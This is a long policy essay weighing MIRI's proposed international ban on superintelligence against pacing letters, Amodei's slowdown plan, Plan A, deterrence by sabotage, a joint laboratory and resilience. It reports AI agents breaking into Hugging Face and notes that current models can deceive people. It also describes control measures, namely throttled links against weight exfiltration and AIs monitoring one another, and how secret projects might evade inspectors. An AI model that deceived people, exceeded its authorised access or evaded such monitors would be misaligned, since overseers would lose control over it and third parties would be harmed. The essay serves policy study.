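In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments do not let private companies enrich uranium without oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The ban's exceptions are meant to limit the benefits lost. But Yudkowsky and Soares complain that heavy regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. That supports their claim that governments can hold back a valuable technology, but it also suggests that controls on a dangerous use can cripple a harmless one.

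Software is also harder to guard than uranium. An owner can notice that uranium is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, then easily make more copies. The nuclear system therefore offers no help once a dangerous model is out of its developer's control.

### Why one failure matters more

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can fail several times and still be worthwhile. For example, the world has lived with North Korea's bombs since 2006. Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence must not appear "even once", so the ban would need a much better record than the treaty's.

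Suppose that N projects try to break the ban, and that each has the same chance p of escaping detection, independently of the others. The chance that inspectors catch them all is (1 − p)ᴺ:

| Chance that each project escapes | 5 projects | 10 projects | 20 projects | 40 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
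| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |

If twenty projects each had a 5% chance of escaping detection, one would get through on average, which in the nuclear case would mean one more nuclear state. Under the ban, there would be a 64% chance of at least one undetected attempt at superintelligence. To be 99% sure of catching all twenty, inspectors could miss no more than about one project in 2,000.

Time has a similar effect. If somebody made a serious attempt every two years, there would be ten in twenty years and forty in eighty. If each attempt had a 5% chance of escaping detection, the chance of catching them all would fall from 60% over twenty years to 13% over eighty. The eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for would therefore require either nearly perfect detection or very few attempts. Good inspections help with both, since fewer governments will try if they expect to be caught.

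North Korea shows that detection alone is not enough. If 5% of projects escape detection and a tenth of those detected continue anyway, each project has a 14.5% chance of continuing, and the chance of stopping all ten projects falls from 60% to 21%.

The calculation is also too pessimistic because a hidden project might not cause a catastrophe. It could have too few chips or the wrong methods, or produce a system that wasn't lethal. If 5% of attempts escaped detection and only one in ten of those led to a catastrophe, the chance of surviving twenty attempts would rise from 36% to 90%. The low training limits are meant to make secret projects less likely to succeed by forcing them to start far behind. The attempts are also not really independent, since a single flaw in the inspections could let several through.

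Nobody can measure these probabilities for AI, but the nuclear record does not suggest that 1% is easy to reach. Iraq hid its enrichment work until 1991, Iran hid its plant at Natanz until 2002, and Libya hid its programme until 2003. None of them had a bomb when their work was exposed, because enriching enough uranium takes years, which gives other governments time to find out. A hidden AI project would also need time to gather chips and work out its methods, but a large enough cluster could then finish the training run within days or weeks.

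## What the ban would cost and when it would end

Inspectors would have to keep a nearly perfect record for as long as the ban lasted, and the ban would have drawbacks throughout. In the MIRI report, Scher and colleagues admit that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, open some paths to authoritarian rule, and hurt industry and financial markets. They give no figures for these drawbacks, but company accounts for 2026 give an idea of the money involved.

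### Who would pay

Chip makers and the builders of data centres would lose the most money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in one quarter, $89 billion of it from data centres, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026).

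Under the MIRI report's proposal, a council could cap chip production at replacements plus modest growth. If the world's roughly 20 million AI chips lasted five years each, replacing them would take 4 million a year. The industry is on course to add about 180 million by the end of 2028, so the cap would prevent most of that growth.

Companies that sell AI models would lose less at first, because they could keep selling the ones they have. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). The ban would also protect these companies, since no newcomer could train a rival model above the limit. But investors have paid for models that don't exist yet, and share prices would presumably fall as soon as governments banned them. Several thousand researchers would also have to find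 other work.

People who are ill or old may lose the most from a ban, while the young and healthy gain the most from caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) answers the book by pointing out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He thinks a superintelligence that did what its makers intended could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people it would have saved would die during a delay.

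Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by stopping dangerous ones. A critic could make the same objection to their ban. They answer that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. That settles the matter if extinction is certain, but not if its chance is 10%.

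### What would stay legal

People could keep using today's chatbots and working them into their jobs, and companies could keep developing self-driving cars. Yudkowsky and Soares also favour exceptions for medical AI if it has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". They think the public is not clamouring for more general models. If a society fears that the ban will slow it down too much, they suggest that it speed up in other areas, for example by building nuclear power stations and giving biochemists more freedom.

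How much people could keep using AI would depend on the inspectors' tools. The agency could order chips switched off if it couldn't tell what they were doing, so some permitted services might lose capacity in the first years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect better verification to widen the range of permitted uses later.

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most patients. If so, a ban that exempted medical AI would cause few extra deaths at first. Trials would presumably slow a superintelligence's cures too, but his main calculation assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence is successfully developed.

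### Whether governments would become too powerful

Critics understandably fear the power the ban would give governments. Governments would supervise most of the world's AI computing, track where certain scientists work, question them and decide which methods they may study. The head of the agency could lower a training limit overnight. Bostrom warns that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could make the future more totalitarian. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* adds that such bodies tend to grow, citing financial regulation after 2008 and aviation after 11 September 2001.

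Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Their ban would bind governments as well as companies, so no state could build what it forbade to others. They also argue that an early ban would be the least intrusive, because training a leading model still takes so many chips that it is hard to hide, whereas governments would have to monitor laptops if progress continued until a laptop was enough.

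Scott Alexander defends similar controls on chips in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, although the plan he supports would slow and supervise AI development rather than halt it. He compares the controls with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database. Most people hardly notice, though doctors and patients face paperwork and occasional shortages. He guesses that chip controls would raise the industry's regulatory burden from about average among American industries to the 95th percentile.

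The comparison is convincing for chips but not for scientists. Nobody forbids chemists to look for a better sedative, or tracks where they work in case they invent one. The ban's limits on research are therefore harder to defend than its limits on hardware, even apart from concerns about free speech.

Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse centralised computing, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They suggest narrow powers, shared international control and openness as safeguards. They argue that the current race is worse, because it might leave control of superintelligence with "perhaps 1-10 individuals" and little public oversight.

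This reply fits badly with the book. A handful of people can rule the world through a superintelligence only if it obeys them, and on Yudkowsky and Soares's premises it would kill them along with everyone else. Readers who accept this don't need the reply, since almost any government is better than extinction. The reply makes more sense alongside the weaker claim of a 10% risk, because the superintelligence might well obey somebody in the other 90% of cases. It is therefore strongest for people who think alignment will probably succeed, and they have the least reason to want a halt that lasts for decades. They might still want a shorter one, to give governments time to decide who should control such a system.

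### What would end the halt

Yudkowsky and Soares do not want a permanent ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they write that somebody would eventually find much more efficient training methods or get past the inspectors. They guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They hope that our descendants will one day explore the stars.

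Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred way to end the ban is to make people more intelligent. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell whether a solution would work without trying it. Einstein worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, from little evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond him could do this kind of work reliably. Unlike an AI, these people would also start with ordinary human motives.

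In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they call it "very uncertain" whether this plan would work, and say that a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades. They also want governments to explore other routes, and say that readers who dislike the plan can still support the ban. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the book's website, adds that smarter people might speed up medicine and science so much that there would be less reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

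Scher and colleagues name other conditions that governments might set before lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree on which alignment methods work.
- Strong controls prevent the misuse and spread of AI.
- A globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The list of conditions is sensible but hard to apply, because the ban would limit experiments to existing models and small new ones. According to the book's first-try argument, years of success with those would not show that a method works on a superintelligence. Experts who accept that argument might never agree that the conditions had been met, while others might agree quite soon, so the length of the halt could depend on which experts governments asked.

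Relying on enhanced humans to end the ban has a similar problem. If the new researchers understood alignment far better than anyone else, ordinary officials would have to take their word that it was safe to go ahead. Governments could also loosen the ban before either group was ready. A majority of the draft treaty's council could raise the training limits, and under the MIRI report the United States and China could raise them together.

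### How far the science of raising intelligence has come

Supporters disagree on how much enhancement they need. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of producing many people seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 205 on the usual scale. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, another post by a supporter, counts a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points as strong.

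Enhancing living adults would be the quickest route, but nobody has come close to such gains. The reading list on the book's website includes one analysis arguing that adults might be able to edit the genes in their own brains, and some speculation about connecting brains to computers.

Most of the list concerns embryos. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), a critical blog post, describes how a large programme might work:

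1. Scientists make huge numbers of eggs and sperm from ordinary cells.
2. They read the genomes of the resulting embryos.
3. They use large genetic studies to identify the variants linked to intelligence.
4. They edit the embryos or select the best ones, and repeat the process over several generations in the laboratory.
5. The final embryos grow to term in artificial wombs.

When the post appeared in November 2025, scientists had managed the first step in mice but not in humans. Reliably editing many genes at once was still a major challenge, and the author knew of no animal that had grown from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb. The author guesses that wide use is 15 to 30 years away. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, and more time to solve alignment, so the whole route would take at least 40 to 50 years.

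That estimate is for a programme producing millions of children. Yudkowsky and Soares want a team of researchers, and women could carry a few thousand children without artificial wombs, so the first stage might be shorter, but the children would take just as long to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that an enhanced person would begin active research 20 to 25 years after birth. Even if the methods worked in 2035, the first researchers would start between about 2055 and 2060.

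The blog post also argues that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. People have selfish drives and can plot against each other, and nobody can read their thoughts or return them to an earlier state. Genetic studies of living people can't show what character someone with a genome far outside the normal range would have. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that modestly enhanced humans would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. They propose raising intelligence slowly, choosing visibly altruistic people and putting them in a well-designed institution.

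Their answer is reasonable for a gain of 30 points but much weaker for seven standard deviations, because there is nobody at that level to study. They also accept that a power grab is a fair worry. Their plan for ending the ban would leave a small group to build superintelligence, which is close to the danger that Scher and colleagues see in the present race.

### Whether the ban could last that long

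A halt that waited for enhanced children might need to last 45 years. The gap between the treaty's two training limits would last that long only if the computing needed for training halved at most about once every seven years, a tenth of the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024.

Even if the research ban succeeded to that extent, training would be a hundred times more efficient by the end. A data centre that once needed 100 days for a training run would need one. Bostrom warns that such a stockpile of chips and methods could make progress explosive once a pause ended, in a world with no experience of slightly weaker systems. Both MIRI texts propose reducing this danger by controlling chip production and algorithms together. Governments could also raise the limit in small steps and test the results, but not if the ban collapsed.

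Bostrom also warns that, over time, members of a pause could cheat through secret programmes, military exemptions could move the work out of public view, or a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone choosing it. The draft treaty requires a review every three years but has no end date. Officials whose careers depended on the ban, and companies whose old models it protected from competition, would have reasons to keep it after the danger had passed.

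The ban could also weaken because it worked. After thirty years without a disaster, many voters would wonder whether there had ever been a threat. Scher and colleagues foresee another bad ending, in which leaders come to fear a secret project so much that they consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they did, they would be working in a hurry, with better methods developed in the meantime.

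### How the verdict depends on the risk

Bostrom compares building superintelligence with never building it by how many years people could expect to live. He assumes that the average person alive has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it now gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 unless x is above 97%, so by this measure building it is better than never building it even at a 95% risk.

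Yudkowsky and Soares propose a delay, so the more useful question is how long a delay would be worthwhile. Suppose a halt of T years removed the risk completely. With a death rate of one in 40 a year, a fraction e^(−T/40) of the people alive today would survive the halt, and the average person would get 40 + 1,360 × e^(−T/40) years. The longest worthwhile halt is the T at which this equals (1 − x) × 1,400. Bostrom also considers a smaller success that raises life expectancy only to 60 years, and the same method works for that case.

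| Chance of extinction without a halt | Longest worthwhile halt if success means 1,400 years | Longest worthwhile halt if success means 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 months | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 4.3 years | 14 years |
| 95% | 153 years | No limit |

The figures overstate the case for the ban, because a real halt would leave some risk and have other downsides. Even so, a 10% risk does not justify waiting 45 years for enhanced humans under either assumption about success, though it could justify a pause of a few years. The near-certain extinction that the book predicts would easily justify a halt of decades. Scher and colleagues argue from the 10% figure but want an agreement that could last for decades, so they need another reason for the extra time.

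Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now, and he wrote in a forum discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he would not endorse this view all things considered. He also notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so his more detailed models recommend somewhat longer waits. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, whom he cares about. He also thinks the average person would scoff if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

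If people who might live over the coming centuries count as much as those alive today, a delay of a few decades matters little compared with the risk of losing them all. Even a 1% risk could then justify a long halt, but only if the halt did not create a comparable danger. Suppose a ban removed most of the risk from superintelligence but brought a 2% chance of ending civilisation through war or a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. The ban would be a mistake if the original risk was 1%, worthwhile at 10%, and clearly so at 95%.

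## How the ban compares with pauses, deterrence and a joint project

The case for a halt of several decades depends partly on what governments could do instead. Other people who fear superintelligence have proposed milder ways to gain time, and some scholars think the danger calls for no special plan. The proposals differ over what should trigger action, who must agree, what inspectors must check, and what happens if alignment proves hard or easy.

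MIRI wants governments, starting with the United States and China, to act now and keep the halt in place until alignment is solved.

### Pauses that depend on a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

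This statement comes closest to the book's demand, because the prohibition would start now. But the signatories proposed no limit on training and no method of enforcement, so a company could keep building larger models and deny that any of them was a superintelligence. On the book's premises, nobody could say which model would be fatal. A supporter could answer that a statement of aims has to come before a treaty, and that governments could use MIRI's limits to carry it out. The requirement of public support also adds to the technical conditions, since voters might reject a superintelligence that experts considered safe.

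In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for less than a ban. In their "Pacing the Frontier" letter, reprinted in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they warned that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,224 signatures within a day or so, and the signatories included senior executives, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By one count that Mowshowitz cites, the signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of those companies' AI staff.

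A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it decent by the standards of 2024. He approved of the request for help and the admission that society might need to buy time. But he argued that security measures and oversight would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence, and that the signatories should have asked for the option to stop. If engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, agreed with much of this but thought far fewer people would have signed if it had included the word "stop".

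A ban would need most of the tools the signatories want, such as ways to check what a rival's chips are doing. The letter therefore helps MIRI's cause even though it leaves the decision to slow down for later. But it doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown, so governments could build the tools and then argue for years about whether it was time to use them.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

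Anthropic's chief executive did call for a slowdown two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says he changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing part in building its successors. He fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that testing the alignment of models that weak was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

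His plan has three steps, and they need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
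3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Companies would continue training models throughout. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

MIRI's objection is the first-try argument that nobody can show that repairs to today's models would hold in a system able to kill everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and that the right choices can make it very small. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation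 of why Amodei believes the risk can be made very small, or of how Anthropic would discover that this belief was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it.

That question separates two kinds of disagreement with MIRI. If Amodei mainly fears that China would carry on, a verified worldwide halt would address his concern. If he thinks halting is a mistake even if everyone does it, only better evidence about alignment could change his mind. His reasons include fear of authoritarian states and confidence that developers can succeed, so inspections alone would probably not persuade him.

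Another difficulty is how little time one company will give up alone. As a first small step, Anthropic will not use a new leading model for research on stronger AI for 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models may separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days. That figure is a poor measure of Amodei's whole proposal, because he also wants a law with speed limits for every company.

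Some activists want AI companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a position known as SURA. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends it, arguing that people building something that might kill everyone should stop. Alexander also wants a global pause but objects to campaigns that focus on unilateral stopping. MIRI estimates that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone, so a single company stopping would gain less time, unless it changed what governments were willing to do.

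Neither government welcomed Amodei's essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that suspicion more plausible.

### Plan A and its slow climb

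The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI, proposed a longer delay in July 2026. Its Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* that the delay would give society time to solve the problems superintelligence brings. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

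1. In the late 2020s the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.
3. In the early 2030s companies train stronger models in these centres, under a ceiling on ability that both countries raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AIs about as able as the best human minds. Up to billions of copies work on alignment and other problems.
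5. Around 2040, when researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. People continue to decide ordinary policy, and superintelligence comes later.

The plan relies on control, which means keeping the AIs in the fourth step from doing harm even if they are untrustworthy. The data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch every action and report anything suspicious to people, who would also read the models' written reasoning. A superintelligence could defeat these measures, so the pause comes before anyone builds one.

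Plan A argues that going too slowly is also dangerous. It predicts that the deal will eventually break down, as nuclear agreements have. Better chips and algorithms would bring dangerous training within reach of a university laboratory, and either country might be hiding chips. Plan A estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to win a decisive advantage.

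The missing 1.5% of 20 million H100-equivalents is 300,000, which at full speed could pass MIRI's training limit in under an hour and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. The ten-year estimate can still be right, because it covers all the research a secret project would have to do, not just one training run. But if governments waited until the world had 200 million chips, the same share would be 3 million.

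### Plan A against a full halt

The AI Futures Project treats the MIRI report as a serious alternative, which it calls Plan S. One of the creators of its *AI 2040* scenario wrote in the discussion under the announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The two groups agree on the chip controls and the first negotiations, and differ mainly over what to do once the race has stopped.

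Supporters of a halt think that an AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to use. Plan A's supporters answer that people could get useful work from such systems by controlling them carefully, and that no one can study the faults of powerful AI without having powerful AI to study. They strongly object that MIRI's agreement would slow alignment research along with everything else. They would rather have governments judge which experiments are safe and allow those.

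Another dispute is over whether to restrict the publication of AI research. A reader of the announcement objected that limits on data centres would not help if somebody published an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. He wanted penalties for spreading new ideas about AI. Plan A would instead have companies publish nearly everything except their models' weights, although it also includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. Its defenders replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. One participant added that if only the American and Chinese governments had such an efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret.

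*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a forum discussion, also responds to the worry about algorithms by arguing that sudden improvements that work with far less computing than the leading models have been rare. That is true of the transformer era, but it is weak evidence about a decade in which billions of AIs do research.

The more AI a country has, the worse the collapse of a deal would be. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, if the deal broke down in 2033, AI would improve itself about 25 times faster than it would without a deal. If it broke down in 2040, AI would improve itself about 600 times faster. A feedback loop that would have taken a year would take about two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and about 15 hours after one in 2040. MIRI's agreement has a milder form of the same problem, because it would cap the number of chips and forbid stronger models.

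But a halt would have to last longer. Plan A would need a deal signed in 2027 to last for 13 years, while a halt that waited for enhanced researchers might need to last 45. If, for illustration, an agreement had the same chance of collapsing every year, and collapse always led to extinction, the longer halt would carry a greater risk of extinction from collapse.

| Chance of collapse each year | Deal lasts 13 years | Deal lasts 45 years |
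|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 40% |
| 5% | 51% | 10% |

At a 5% yearly risk of collapse, Plan A would be the better choice if its method had more than about a one-in-five chance of working, even if the longer halt was certain to end well if it held. At 2%, the method would need slightly better than even odds. Yudkowsky and Soares would put its chances far below either figure. The calculation understates the case for the halt, because a deal that failed after 30 years might still leave people better prepared, and a collapse under Plan A would happen with stronger AI in the world.

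Some of Plan A's supporters also question the purpose of a halt. They say MIRI's agreement has no exit plan because it would leave decisions about restarting to a governing body. MIRI's defenders answer that later officials will know more and that the extra time could be used for human enhancement. One of the scenario's creators sees enhancement as only one of several ways to be better prepared. He worries that brilliant children might race to superintelligence faster, and doubts that any programme could raise the whole population's intelligence within 30 years.

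Other critics attack Plan A from opposite sides. Some say it gives too little thought to how countries would govern the deal. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the scenario's creators accepts that nations would have to handle much case by case, but thinks this would still be better than the present. Séb Krier objects that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves no room for trial and error, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz notes that many objections come from opposite sides and takes this as a sign that the scenario is doing something right, though it doesn't show that the plan would work.

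The camps' practical proposals moved closer together in December. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard for a deal such as Plan A or Plan S. If China insisted on racing, he writes, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. He rejects Amodei's domestic slowdown because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead.

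### Deterrence by sabotage

All of these plans need rivals to cooperate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a plan for governments that will not cooperate. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack power stations and cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres.

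Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists, because data centres are easy to damage and no great power would accept a rival gaining control over it. They want governments to make the threat more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside. A rival's dangerous project would trigger a response. States don't have to sign an agreement, but each must believe that the others are watching and will act.

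Progress in AI is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch. A laboratory might make its decisive advance through a better algorithm, with no change in its buildings or power use. OpenAI itself took a week after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face to work out that they were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A foreign government would probably take even longer to learn of a purely internal advance. The red line is also vague. States that disagreed about what counts as a bid for dominance might strike too early and start a war, or wait until sabotage could no longer help.

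In 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team raised the problem of unclear red lines in deterrence. The ban also allows force as a last resort, but its members would first inspect a project and judge it against published limits. Defenders of deterrence reply that governments can clarify their red lines by talking to each other, and that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets. Deterrence is more realistic in that it needs much less political agreement than a treaty. But if talks produced red lines precise enough to monitor, and inspections to check them, the result would look much like MIRI's proposed agreement.

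Sabotage also does nothing to make AI safer. If alignment is hard, rivals could each stay just below the point that would provoke sabotage and keep building stronger systems. If alignment is easy, they might destroy projects that would have done no harm.

### One international laboratory

Supporters of a joint project would give one institution the right to build advanced AI and ban such work everywhere else. A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis called this institution the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Member states would run it together, keep it highly secure and share its benefits. With no competitors, its scientists could take as long as they needed, and governments would have fewer reasons to start secret projects.

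A joint project needs almost every check that a ban needs, because inspectors would still have to keep everyone else from training large models. Its supporters think it offers governments more in return than a ban does. The project could also study models stronger than MIRI's limits allow. Under Plan A, several companies in different countries would do this instead.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that international agreement would not give a joint project the knowledge it lacks. A worldwide partnership of alchemists, they argue, would have been no better at making gold than a single alchemist. They accept the proposal's ban on everyone else, but ask why people who lack the necessary science should have a laboratory at all.

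Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the managers of a joint project would keep saying no. As evidence they cite Chernobyl and Challenger, the same two disasters they use to argue against licensing. They joke that three delays seem to be the human limit, and imagine an international institute pressing "go" after its own safety test had failed three times.

Advocates of a joint project could answer that Chernobyl and NASA had strong reasons to meet a schedule, which a laboratory without rivals might lack. They could also require several governments to approve each larger model, so that no embarrassed manager could decide alone. These safeguards against haste would only work if some of the people voting could recognise a dangerous design. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as one of the conditions for ending the halt, so the disagreement is partly about order. MIRI wants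 the science done before the laboratory is built.

### Preparing for ordinary harms

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind all these plans. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to take decades because companies and governments are slow to change how they work, and they doubt that greater intelligence alone would give an AI power over the world.

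Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. Governments would strengthen defences against cyberattacks, report incidents and learn more about how people use AI. They would act when harm appears or looks likely, and would not need a worldwide agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also think that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

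Yudkowsky and Soares's reply follows from their premise that nobody recovers from extinction. Resilience works when people survive a harm and can learn from it, as has been the case with every AI incident so far. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with both views. It did minimal economic damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic.

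Plan A's supporters rely heavily on the prediction that AI will have large effects. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of it matters much. A reader replied that slowing down would still delay those innovations. MIRI's halt would lose more of them than Plan A, which allows stronger models after a few years.

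### Which beliefs favour which plan

| Plan | What triggers action | Who must agree | What to verify | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ban | The present risk | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Chips, their use and research | The halt continues if the deal lasts | Years of lost benefits |
| October 2025 statement | The present risk | Governments, with public support needed to lift it | Not specified | The prohibition stays | Scientists and the public can lift it |
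| Amodei's pacing | Fast progress and recent incidents | Companies, then democracies, then China if possible | Company practices, through embedded evaluators | A short delay is probably too little, unless companies stop | Little lost |
| Plan A | The approach of an intelligence explosion | The United States and China | Nearly all chips and what they do | Controlled AIs may fail to solve it before the deal ends | Large benefits in the 2030s |
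| Deterrence | A rival's bid for dominance | Nobody, though talks help | Rivals' progress, through spying | Delay without a solution | Sabotage of harmless projects |
| Joint project | A decision to end the race | Nearly every capable state | Chips elsewhere, and the laboratory itself | Officials may press on | Shared benefits |
| Resilience | Actual or likely harms | Mostly national governments | Incidents and use | No protection if one failure is fatal | The fewest restrictions |

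MIRI's ban is the best choice for someone who thinks that alignment needs a new science, that near-human AI cannot safely develop it, and that the United States and China can keep an agreement for decades. For someone who doubts the last point, the ban loses much of its advantage over Plan A. The October 2025 statement suits people who share MIRI's fear but do not trust its numbers, or who think the public should decide. The statement can win support now, but governments would still need a plan to enforce it.

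Plan A makes most sense to people who expect alignment to be difficult, think well-guarded AIs could do most of the work on it, and believe the two governments will cooperate closely for about a decade. If that cooperation is out of reach and careful engineering can handle most of the danger, Amodei's slowdown is the better choice, because it can start in one company and keeps the American lead. The slowdown is a poor choice for anyone who thinks alignment will take twenty years.

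Deterrence is a fallback if governments won't make a deal but can monitor each other's laboratories well. A joint project makes sense if the race causes most of the danger and an international body can resist pressure to hurry. Resilience is best if superintelligence is very distant or would be much less powerful than the other plans assume.

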